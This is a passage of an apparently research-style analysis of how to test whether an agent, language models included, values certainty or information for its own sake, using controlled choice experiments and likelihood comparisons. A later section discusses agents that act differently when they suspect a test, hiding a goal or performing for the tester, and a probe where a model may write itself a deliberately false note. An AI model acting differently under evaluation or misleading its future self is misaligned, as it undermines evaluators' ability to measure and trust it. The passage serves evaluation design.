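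|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reading on the display | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Watches, if noise counts as a reading | Doesn't pay |
| Unfamiliar observations | Soon loses interest | Soon loses interest | Doesn't pay | Keeps watching | Doesn't pay |
| One side being the true one (state-based) | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays only when that side is likelier | Ignores it | Doesn't pay |
| Certainty about the side | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays whichever side is likelier | Ignores it | May accept |
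| Accuracy about the side | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays whichever side is likelier | Ignores it | Refuses |
| Staying uncertain about the side | Refuses even if free | Doesn't pay | Refuses even if free | Ignores it | Refuses |

Real agents choose less reliably than this. If each look subtracts 0.05 from the reward and choice precision is 10, an agent with a state-based reward takes the useless look 38% of the time. An agent with a weight of 1 on information takes it 69% of the time, but takes the scrambled look only 38% of the time. An agent that receives 0.25 for any reading takes each look 88% of the time. The difference in how often an agent takes the two looks is therefore better evidence than whether it sometimes takes one.

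### Paying for information it can't use

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran the first two tests on people. Each trial was a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Participants chose between two sets of cards, then watched five cards turn over while they waited for the result. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were random. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. The choice did not affect the chance of winning.

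In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative set on 44% of trials. They gave up 2.9% of the available winnings, about a quarter of what they would have lost by choosing it every time. They chose it less often when it cost more, but their overall rate stayed steady over seven blocks of trials, so they weren't just learning how the lottery worked. Another 40 people behaved similarly in a second experiment, and chose the informative set slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

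Bennett and colleagues checked whether people chose the informative set more than 0% of the time at each price above zero, but occasional random choices would be enough to produce that result. Their comparison of two models is stronger evidence, because both models allowed for random choices. In one, people valued only money, and in the other they also incurred a penalty for remaining uncertain. The model with the penalty fitted 37 of the 40 people better, and it still fitted better overall when the researchers left out the free trials. They note that a bonus for information would predict the same choices as a penalty for uncertainty. This ambiguity is harmless for an analyst, since both are belief-dependent rewards.

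A more serious difficulty is that the hidden fact was the participant's own payoff. Economists often model a taste for early news by applying a curved function φ to the value of future outcomes. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) gives a local measure of how strongly people with this taste prefer information they cannot use. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ) and a discount factor δ, the measure is (1 − δ)/θ, which is positive if the person discounts the future and zero otherwise. An agent that dislikes risk and discounts the future might therefore give up reward for early news about its payoffs without caring about certainty in general.

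People may also want news because they enjoy looking forward to something good. Suppose an agent will receive two prizes and can learn one of them early. The first is 0 or 10 points and the second is 50 or 52, with equal probabilities. Learning either prize removes 0.693 nats of entropy, so an agent that wants low entropy has no preference. An agent that wants to reduce the variance of its total asks about the first prize, and one that enjoys anticipating a large prize asks about the second. In similar choices, many people prefer to learn about the prize with the higher average, which a wish to reduce uncertainty about the total doesn't explain.

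An analyst can avoid both problems by using a hidden fact that affects no payoff, such as which side of the sensor is correct when nobody will name that side. An agent that gives up some of its payoff to learn this fact isn't just seeking early information about its reward.

### The agent may expect a later use

The agent might still suspect that somebody will later ask it to name the side for a reward of 1. One look then raises its expected reward by 0.25 times the probability it assigns to being asked. If looking reduces its reward by 0.05, an agent with a state-based reward will look when that probability is above 20%.

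Collecting more choices between sources of information won't settle this. Frankel and Kamenica show that measures of uncertainty that are concave and zero at certainty can be read as the loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. (In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (2023), Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine point out an error in the statement of Frankel and Kamenica's second theorem. The scored report and the guess described earlier reproduce entropy and the largest probability directly, so those two cases don't depend on it.)

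An agent's choices can show that it values information for a single later decision. If it would switch actions at a belief of 0.8, a final look from 0.5 is worthless because it can't move the belief as far as 0.8, while one from 0.75 is valuable. A negative-entropy reward would give value to both looks. But an agent that expects many possible decisions, with different switching points, can also value every look. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives a more general test, which checks whether observed choices between information sources fit a convex preference that never ranks a less informative source higher. Choices that pass also fit someone who imagines several possible decision problems and judges each source by its usefulness in the worst of them.

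To control for looking that is motivated by an expected use, the analyst can guarantee that any later question will come with the correct answer attached. Looking then has no instrumental value, even if the agent is sure that a question is coming. This is better than promising that no question will follow, which the agent might not believe. The analyst should demonstrate the guarantee over many episodes, then compare how often the agent looks with and without it. The drop in looking estimates how much of it came from an expected use.

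For a language model, the analyst can also examine preferences over situations. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. In one, the first start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second 20%. If rewards on the endings alone can account for a model's preferences among all four states, the model values the starts for what they lead to. An analyst could use "knows the side" and "doesn't know the side" as the two starts and give them the same chance of a good ending. Rewards on the endings couldn't explain a preference for knowing. Expressed preferences may differ from what a model does when it has to give something up to look, so this test should supplement the choice test.

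### Scrambling the display

A scrambled display has the same lights, timing and price as the real one, but its readings are random and the agent knows it. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why this comparison is necessary. Participants chose between two options that each gave points half the time, after a 20-second wait. They had to learn from experience that one option averaged 40 points and the other 60. For 47 participants, the 40-point option also showed immediately whether they had won, while another 52 got no early information from either option.

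The odds of choosing the worse option were 1.76 times as high when it was informative, though the 95% interval ran from 1.03 to 2.98. In both groups, those odds fell by about 59% over the 60 trials. Without the comparison group, an observer might have concluded that people were losing interest in information, when they were probably learning which option paid more. In a second experiment with 253 students, information again made the worse option more popular, with an odds ratio of 1.46, but it made no detectable difference when the informative option already paid more. Embrey and colleagues also asked people what they thought each option paid, and found no consistent sign that they gave higher estimates when an option was informative. An analyst should make the same check on an agent, because an agent that misjudges how much reward it gives up for information doesn't show how much it values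 that information.

The agent might also disengage from the scrambled display, making the real one seem attractive by comparison. Bennett and colleagues guarded against this by showing a white X in place of a card on about 10% of trials. Participants lost $1 if they failed to respond, and they responded equally well with both sets of cards. The same method would work for an artificial agent.

Scrambling is less effective against habits from training. An agent may have learned to consult anything that looks informative because doing so led to reward during training. *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’* argues that a learned bias like this can explain why animals choose to see cues they can't use, even if they place no value on information. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes a common version of the idea, in which a signal that regularly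 comes before food becomes rewarding itself. *To know or not to know* explains that, on this account, the animal seeks the "good news" signal and is less put off by bad news, so its choice need not depend on uncertainty.

The analyst can use two one-sided displays to test whether an agent wants low entropy or is attracted to good news. Suppose the state can be left or right, and right came with a reward in training. One display shows a green light half the time when the state is right, and is otherwise blank. The other shows a red light half the time when the state is left, and is otherwise blank. If the agent starts out thinking the two states are equally likely, each display reduces its entropy by 0.216 nats on average. An agent that wants low entropy therefore has no preference between them, whereas an agent attracted to good news prefers the green one. *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction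 in ‘Observing Behavior’* reports that similar experiments on people have given confusing results, perhaps because people's beliefs about what they can control affect their choices. A preference for green doesn't rule out a belief-dependent reward, since the agent might enjoy believing that the state is right.

A more general control for habit is to change how the agent gets information. For example, the familiar button could produce random readings, while getting real readings requires an unfamiliar sequence of two or three actions. An agent acting from habit should keep pressing the old button, at least for a while, whereas an agent that seeks certainty should work out the new sequence once it understands the change.

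For language-model agents, the analyst also has to check that the agent uses what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed solutions in the environments of leading agents and found that the agents regularly discovered the solutions but ignored them. More suitable tools, reasoning budgets and prompts narrowed the gap between discovery and use but didn't close it. If an agent's stated probabilities and bets don't change after a reading, its willingness to pay for readings is little evidence that it seeks certainty. Random sampling can also look like curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that current language-model agents explore by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution, without using what they find to improve a predictive model. An agent that explores this way should choose real and scrambled displays equally often.

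### Freezing a drifting state

Now suppose the true side switches with probability 0.2 at each step. The agent believes with probability 0.9 that the true side is the right one, and it has no more looks. After one step, its belief falls to 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. If it can freeze the state, it can keep its belief at 0.9 and avoid this 0.248-nat increase.

An agent that receives 1 whenever the state is "right" would also freeze it here, because freezing raises its expected reward for that step by 0.16. The analyst should therefore repeat the test at a belief of 0.1 that the state is "right", where freezing would lower this agent's expected reward by 0.16 and it would let the state drift. Freezing in both cases rules out a reward that depends only on which side is correct, but it fits a certainty reward, because freezing keeps the agent's uncertainty 0.248 nats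 lower at either belief.

The agent might dislike change, which is a preference about the world. To check this, the analyst can offer an action that makes the side alternate at every step. The agent can still keep track of the side, so its belief in right moves between 0.9 and 0.1 while the entropy of its belief stays at 0.325. An agent that wants certainty should give up as much for this action as for freezing the side, while one that dislikes change should give up nothing for it. An agent that wants its beliefs to stay the same would also give up nothing, so a refusal would not distinguish between these last two agents.

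### Endless noise

A source of random observations with no connection to the side should not interest an agent that wants certainty about the side. But noise can attract agents for several other reasons. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, studied this attraction in people who explored a network of 61 pictures by choosing among three actions. One route led to a reward. A branch led into a set of 50 pictures where two of the three actions jumped to another picture at random.

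The 57 people in the analysis knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. The experimenters made one goal far easier to reach than the others, and varied its value from person to person. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had a reason to keep looking for a better one, and their searches didn't get shorter over the later rounds. But some of the 17 people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept going into the random region, where they had nothing more to gain.

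Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models that included a reward for novelty, information gain or surprise with one that had no such reward. Novelty, meaning how rarely a picture had appeared, explained most people's choices best, and information gain came second. An agent seeking information gain would have explored the random region less as it learned how the region worked. Forgetting the way to the goal isn't an obvious explanation for people's choices, because 30 of the 57 could draw the whole route afterwards. The researchers caution that their model, which has about 30 parameters, is better read as a summary of behaviour than as a description of the process in people's heads. They also leave open whether the same drives operate in experiments on useless information, such as the card experiment.

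Novelty depends on how often the agent has seen something, and requires no belief about a hidden state. Attraction to noise is therefore poor evidence for a certainty reward, and an analyst who doesn't consider novelty could easily mistake a novelty reward for a certainty reward. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) separates novelty from surprise by comparing the repeating sequence AAABAAAB with a random sequence that is 75% A. B is equally rare in both, but an agent that has learned the pattern is surprised by B only in the random sequence. An agent that seeks surprise should prefer the random sequence, and one that responds only to rarity should have no preference.

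### Becoming sure but wrong

The last test in the table separates certainty from accuracy. The analyst offers the agent a way to change how it updates its beliefs, which would make it more confident but no better informed. With a language model, one way to do this is to let the model write a note for a later session in which it won't remember writing the note.

Suppose the model has seen one "right" reading, so its belief is 0.75. It can leave its later self a note that gives the reading with either the sensor's true accuracy or a false claim that the sensor is 99% accurate. The false note would lead its later self to a belief of 0.99. Negative entropy would rise by 0.506, but the expected logarithmic score under the model's current belief would fall by 0.596. If the note affects nothing else, the false version would help a model whose goal is to make its later beliefs certain and hurt one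 whose goal is to make them accurate.

Only a false note is informative here, because an honest one could have other explanations. Developers may have trained the model to be truthful, or the model may seek certainty but evaluate the future with its current update rule, so that it gains nothing from changing that rule, as in the analysis by Everitt and colleagues. Carelessness could produce a false note too, so the analyst should also offer a note that understates the sensor's accuracy. A careless model might choose either false note, but one that seeks certainty would avoid the understatement.

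Faking the sensor doesn't give the agent certainty. As with the delusion box, pressing a button that makes the display show "right" whichever side is correct can't change the agent's belief. Even if the agent isn't sure the button works, pressing it makes the display less informative. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the display is still honest, looking at it after pressing the button provides 0.043 nats of information on average, about a third of the 0.131 from an untouched sensor. An agent that wants certainty and updates correctly therefore prefers to leave the sensor alone. A test that offers a fake sensor would detect agents with goals about their observations, such as Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, but miss agents that want certainty.

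### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave differently. Most simply, it may expect to need the information later, because many tests end with a question. An agent that wants only a good score might therefore give something up to get an answer it has no apparent need for. The guarantee that any question will come with its answer removes this motive, provided the agent believes the guarantee.

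The agent may also try to behave as it thinks the tester wants. The analyst can test for this by describing extra checks as careful work in some episodes and as waste in others, while keeping the prices and information the same. If the agent pays for real readings only when the instructions praise care, the instructions explain its behavior better than a certainty reward does. Scrambled displays can't replace this control, because an agent trying to look curious would also choose the real display.

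An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can hide a goal as well as imitate one. An agent that wants certainty might decline to look at information it can't use whenever it notices a test. The analyst should therefore place some of these offers inside ordinary work, where looking takes extra steps or computing time. Logs may already contain suitable cases, such as an agent checking a result after submitting a final answer it can no longer change. These checks could be habits, so they should also be compared with uninformative checks. If they are common in ordinary work but disappear in situations that look like tests, the agent's refusals in the tests shouldn't count as evidence against a certainty reward.

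## Fitting and comparing the rewards, with a worked example

Suppose an analyst offers the agent at the sensor 20 looks it can't use, and the agent takes 14 of them. An agent that wants certainty might do that, but so might one that likes the display or one that chooses partly at random. The analyst can compare these explanations by calculating how probable each one makes the agent's choices.

### The procedure

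1. Choose the candidate rewards. Write each as a formula with as few unknown numbers as possible, such as a weight w on information gain, and decide in advance which values those numbers may take.
2. For each candidate, solve the value equation to find what every action is worth at every belief the agent can reach.
3. Use the softmax formula to calculate each candidate's likelihood from the recorded choices.
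4. Compare the likelihoods. The ratio of two likelihoods is a Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds.
5. Predict what the agent will do in a situation that played no part in the fit, and then test the prediction.

Skipping the second step distorts the estimated weight. With a penalty of 0.05 and a choice precision of 10, an agent with a weight of 1 on information takes a single optional look 69% of the time. If the agent may look twice, the value of the first look rises from 0.081 to 0.130 because it makes a second look possible, and the agent takes it 79% of the time. An analyst who ignored the second look would estimate the weight at 1.4 instead of 1.

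Scoring the behaviour by each candidate reward is not a substitute for comparing likelihoods. Agents can be bad at getting what their reward favours, so a high score doesn't identify the reward. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, scored adults, children and trained agents this way in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. One of their measures was the entropy of the states a player visited, which is high when the player sees many different situations. The agents trained with an entropy-based reward scored lower on this measure than the other trained agents, including those rewarded for the game's own achievements.

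### Forty trials at the sensor

The agent starts each trial with a belief of 0.5, may look once for a penalty of 0.05, and never names a side. The analyst has already estimated the choice precision at 10.

As before, a state-based reward predicts a look on 38% of trials, and negative entropy with a weight of 1 predicts 69%. Each look therefore multiplies the odds on the entropy reward by 0.692/0.378, or 1.83, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.308/0.622, or 0.495. With 14 looks and 6 refusals, the Bayes factor is about 71.

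How this changes the posterior depends on the prior. If these were the only two candidates and the analyst had given the entropy reward a prior of 1%, because nothing in training rewarded certainty, its posterior would be 42%. With a prior of 20%, its posterior would be 95%.

An observation-based reward of 0.131 for any reading on the display gives a look the same net value, so it fits the 20 trials exactly as well as the entropy reward. The analyst therefore runs 20 more trials with a scrambled display, and the agent looks on 8 of them. The display reward still predicts a look on 69% of trials, but the entropy reward predicts a look on only 38%, because a random reading provides no information. These trials favour the entropy reward over the display reward by a factor of about 36.

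| Candidate | Predicted looks, real display | Predicted looks, scrambled display | Likelihood relative to the entropy reward | Posterior from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | 38% | 38% | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.131 for any reading | 69% | 69% | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Negative entropy, weight of 1 | 69% | 38% | 1 | 0.96 |

### How much depends on the fixed numbers

These Bayes factors somewhat overstate the evidence for the entropy reward, because each one compares single values. A display reward of 0.131 fits the scrambled trials badly, but a display reward of 0.07 would predict looking on 55% of all 40 trials, and the Bayes factor favoring the entropy reward over it is only about 6.

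A fairer comparison gives each family a range of parameter values and averages the likelihood over them. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and the display reward is equally likely to take each of the four values that make a look at the real display worth the same as it is under those values of w. The entropy family's average likelihood is then 10 times the display family's and 33 times that of the state-based reward. The evidence still favors the entropy family, but less strongly.

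The scrambled trials also provide an estimate of the choice precision β. If the agent wants only certainty, a scrambled look is worth −0.05 to it, so how often it looks depends on β alone:

ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.05β, which gives β = 8.1

Putting this into the equation for the real display gives the weight:

ln(0.7/0.3) = 8.1 × (0.131w − 0.05), which gives w = 1.2

Twenty trials are too few for this. One fewer look at the scrambled display would have given a precision of 12.4 and a weight of 0.9, and one more would have given a precision of 4.0 and a weight of 2.0. With ten looks out of 20, the estimated precision would be zero, and no weight could be calculated. Choices between known payoffs that differ by more than 0.05 are a better way to measure precision.

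Measuring the precision separately also makes the main comparison more decisive. If the precision is instead fitted for each candidate reward, the state-based reward does best at β = 0, where the agent chooses at random. The best-fitting entropy reward then beats it by a factor of less than 8, compared with 71 when the precision was known to be 10.

The number of trials needed depends on how much the agent values information. If the weight on information is 1, it takes about 23 trials with the real display, on average, to reach a Bayes factor of 100 over a state-based reward. If the weight is 0.3, which training on the sensor task couldn't have ruled out, it takes about 240. A short test can therefore detect a strong preference for certainty but will often miss a weak one.

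### Predicting a new situation

The 40 trials don't rule out other belief-dependent rewards. An agent rewarded for the largest probability in its belief, with a weight of 0.52, also values the first look at 0.131 and a scrambled look at 0, so this reward has the same likelihood as the entropy reward.

To tell the two rewards apart, the analyst can show the agent one reading before making the offer, so that it starts at a belief of 0.75. On average, another look would then reduce entropy by 0.099 nats but leave the largest probability unchanged. The entropy reward predicts that the agent will look on 62% of these trials, and the largest-probability reward predicts 38%. If the agent looks on 13 of 20 trials, the results favour the entropy reward by a factor of 20.

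A new situation can also show that every candidate is wrong. Suppose the agent looked on only 2 of the 20 trials. Even under the candidates that predict the fewest looks, the probability of a result this low is 0.6%. A Bayes factor would still rank one candidate best, because it only compares the candidates with one another. The analyst should therefore check whether the result is very surprising under the best candidate and, if so, look for a missing reward.

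### What existing methods can recover

Several methods infer goals from how an agent gathers information. Some of them can represent an agent that values information for its own sake, but their published experiments don't estimate how much an agent values it.

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) studies an agent that chooses tests, such as medical ones, and must reach a decision before an uncertain deadline. The agent's loss combines penalties for a wrong decision, for missing the deadline and for each test. The method finds the weights on these penalties that best explain the agent's choices. It uses softmax probabilities and produces a distribution over weights, much as in the example above. In one simulation, an agent gave one kind of mistake before surgery a weight of 0.75 and the other a weight of 0.25. The method recovered these weights from 300 episodes.

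In that loss, information has value only because it reduces expected loss, so a liking for information would look like a smaller penalty for testing. On its first look at the sensor, an agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on information acts as though the penalty were 0.024 instead of 0.05. Above a weight of 0.38, the apparent penalty would be negative, which the model doesn't allow.

The analyst can add another class of strategies, called "infomax", which chooses tests by a weighted entropy. Jarrett and van der Schaar show how to calculate whether this class or the optimal one is more probable. That is close to the comparison an analyst needs, although the simulated agents in their inverse examples are either optimal or short-sighted. Jarrett and van der Schaar also treat infomax as an approximate way to reach good decisions. Since every completed episode ends in a decision, a good fit for infomax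 could mean that the agent values information or that it uses information gain as a rule of thumb for making good decisions. Episodes without a decision would help to separate the two.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a more general framework, in which the analyst picks a model of how the agent plans, fixes some of its parameters and infers the rest. The planners it lists include the ρ-POMDP, so an analyst could estimate a weight on information by leaving that weight free.

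Their own experiments instead estimate how consistently the agent picks the best action, how optimistic its model of the world is, and how it responds to surprise in its successive beliefs. In principle, the last parameter can show either aversion or attraction to surprise. But they searched over its logarithm, which restricts the parameter to positive values, so the search could find only aversion.

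Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They assumed a certainty-threshold reward, which gave a clinician 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition and −1 for each brain scan. They fixed this reward in advance and inferred only the clinicians' biases, finding, for example, that clinicians were less optimistic about patients over 75. If the clinicians wanted a different level of certainty, or wanted certainty only to choose a treatment, the fitted biases might reflect the error in the assumed reward.

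Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need much less data about what the agent saw. Their agent takes readings until it decides to stop, and then acts. The analyst knows the true state and the final action, but not the readings or the accuracy of the sensor. The agent does this in several environments that differ only in the costs it faces when it stops. If μₘ is its strategy in environment m, the analyst looks for stopping costs sₘ that satisfy

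J(μₘ, sₘ) ≤ J(μₙ, sₘ) for every m and n

where J is the expected total cost. In words, the strategy the agent used in each environment must do at least as well there as any strategy it used elsewhere. If no such costs exist, the agent's behaviour isn't consistent with optimal stopping. If some do, the method returns the whole set of them, and more environments make the set smaller. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also bound how often the test gives the wrong answer when the data are limited.

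This method has no term for liking information, and passing the test doesn't show that the agent lacks such a liking. A fixed liking and the cost of taking readings both depend on the agent's strategy and not on the stopping costs. If the analyst treats the cost of readings as a free parameter, the liking just lowers the estimate of that cost.

*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) builds information gain into the reward. It assumes that the agent minimises expected free energy, and divides the reward into a preference over observations and an information term. The method learns the preference from an expert's behaviour but fixes the information term's weight at 1, so it assumes that every agent values information for its own sake. If the agent at the sensor didn't value information this way, the method would have to infer that it dislikes readings, to cancel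 the 0.131 added by the information term.

### Curiosity without a belief term

When the right kind of reward isn't among the candidates, a method can still fit the behavior well by adjusting a reward of the wrong kind. This is illustrated by a study in which two groups of ten mice explored a 127-node maze in the dark for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at the end of one corridor. The other group had free access to water outside the maze and found none inside.

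Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, wanted a reward that could change as a mouse became tired, thirsty or curious. They wrote it as

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a map that assigns a reward to every place in the maze, and αₖ,ₜ is that map's weight at time t. The weights drift gradually, and Ashwood and colleagues estimated them together with the maps. They chose the number of maps by how well the model predicted runs they had left out of the fit.

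The method found a "water" map and a "home" map for the thirsty mice, and a "home" map and a map that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore" for the others. The explore map assigns a reward to many places in the maze, with a very low value at home and a very high value at a node near home. Its weight is positive when a mouse enters the maze, and the home map's weight rises later in the run. This model predicted the left-out runs much better than methods with a fixed reward.

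The model can represent curiosity only as a reward for being in particular places. A mouse that wanted to know the maze's layout, one that was checking for changes and one that enjoyed running could all produce an explore map. The data selection also made learning harder to see. The researchers used a clustering step to find similar runs in both groups. It left out about the first 25 runs of each thirsty mouse, when a mouse has most to learn about the layout.

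The same thing can happen at the sensor. Suppose an agent with a weight of 1 on information is offered three looks per episode. It considers each offer on its own and has to accept the first two. The first look is worth 0.131, the second 0.099 and the third 0.079 on average. An analyst who considered only a display reward that changes over time would conclude that the agent was getting bored with the display.

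At the third offer, the agent looks 50% of the time if the first two readings agreed, which leaves it 90% sure, and 69% of the time if they disagreed, which returns its belief to 0.5. The drifting display reward wrongly predicts 57% in both cases. A comparable test in the maze would be to change one branch and see whether the mice go there more often, since the explore map would assign the same rewards as before.

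Later work on the same mice better estimated when their goals changed. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaced the gradual drift with switches between separate intentions, and labelled the intentions of the mice with free water "exploring" and "tired". *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) let the intention depend on the mouse's history. On the thirsty mice it reached a test log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier history-dependent method. In one of its three intentions, exploration, the mouse spreads its choices over the outer nodes with no main target.

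These models are better at predicting when a mouse will explore, but an intention called "explore" describes how the mouse moves without identifying what it wants. Predicting held-out runs from the same maze doesn't identify that either, because if a preference for certain places and a desire to learn lead to similar movements there, both can predict those runs well.

### Rewards that can fit anything

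If an analyst lets ρ take any value at any belief to avoid missing a candidate, the resulting reward can fit almost any record, including its random variation.

Suppose we offer an agent with a state-based reward a useless look 20 times at each of three belief levels: 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. It should look 38% of the time at each level, but by chance it looks 9, 6 and 8 times. A free-form reward can match these counts exactly by assigning a look the values 0.030, −0.035 and 0.009. Read literally, these values mean that the agent likes information when it knows nothing, dislikes it when fairly sure and likes it slightly when nearly certain. The fitted reward makes the observed choices 1.7 times as probable as the true reward does, but on another 60 trials it would typically make the choices less probable than the true reward does, by about the same factor.

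More trials would remove this kind of error. But the theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that even unlimited data would leave one free number in the reward for each belief the agent can reach.

Part of this freedom comes from potential-based shaping, which Cao and colleagues discuss. Shaping adds γΦ(b′) − Φ(b) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the belief. It doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the additions along any path cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting belief.

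If Φ is negative entropy, the added term is H(b) − γH(b′), which looks much like a reward for information gain. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes its reward, which encourages a language model to learn about the user, as shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If a reward has exactly this form, an optimal agent's choices cannot reveal it.

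But the cancellation requires the agent to give back its accumulated bonus when the episode ends. At the sensor, an agent that received 0.131 for a look and then lost it on stopping would still value the look at −0.05 and look 38% of the time. If it kept the bonus, it would look 69% of the time. An analyst who finds a curiosity bonus in the training code should check what happens to it at the end of an episode.

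Shaping also connects two of the belief-dependent candidates, information gain and negative entropy. If the task never ends and the hidden state doesn't change, an agent with a weight of w on information gain behaves exactly like one with a weight of (1 − γ)w on negative entropy at every step. With γ = 0.95, a weight of 1 on information gain is equivalent to a weight of 0.05 on negative entropy. The two rewards lead to different behaviour only if the task can end or the state can change. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that an agent's goal concerns its beliefs without knowing which of these two goals it has.

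The problem gets worse if the analyst allows any model of planning as well as any reward. Jarrett and colleagues point to a "no free lunch" result that an analyst who assumes nothing about how an agent plans can learn nothing useful about it from behaviour alone. For example, reversing the sign of every reward and of the choice precision leaves every predicted choice unchanged. An agent that wants certainty and plans well therefore looks the same as one that hates certainty and reliably picks the worst option by its own rewards.

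A limited planning horizon can hide part of the reward too. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that discount the future non-exponentially, including agents that count rewards fully up to some number of steps and ignore everything later. They prove that the behaviour of such an agent generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for its reward. For example, if an agent considers only its immediate reward, its behaviour shows how it ranks the actions available at each belief, but not how much reward it would give up at one belief to reach another. Longer plans depend on that trade-off, so an analyst who studies a short-sighted agent shouldn't expect to learn what a more far-sighted agent with the same reward would do.

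One remedy is to use formulas with very few unknown numbers. Negative entropy has one, its weight, which determines how valuable a look is under every possible belief. A record that didn't match the resulting pattern would count against the formula, whereas a free-form reward could be fitted to any pattern.

Testing the agent in several environments also helps. For example, the analyst can change the sensor's accuracy and either tell the agent or let it learn the new accuracy before the test. With a 75% accurate sensor, the entropy, largest-probability and display rewards all predict that the agent will take a useless look from 0.5 on 69% of trials. With a 90% accurate sensor, they predict 96%, 83% and 69% respectively. A free-form reward fitted at 75% accuracy makes no prediction for beliefs the agent had not reached at that accuracy, such as the 0.988 it would reach after two matching readings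 at 90%.

The analyst should choose a held-out situation in which the leading candidate rewards predict different behavior, and should write down each candidate's prediction before running the test. Holding out a random sample of the original trials detects overfitting to noise, but it can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behavior in every situation the agent has already faced.
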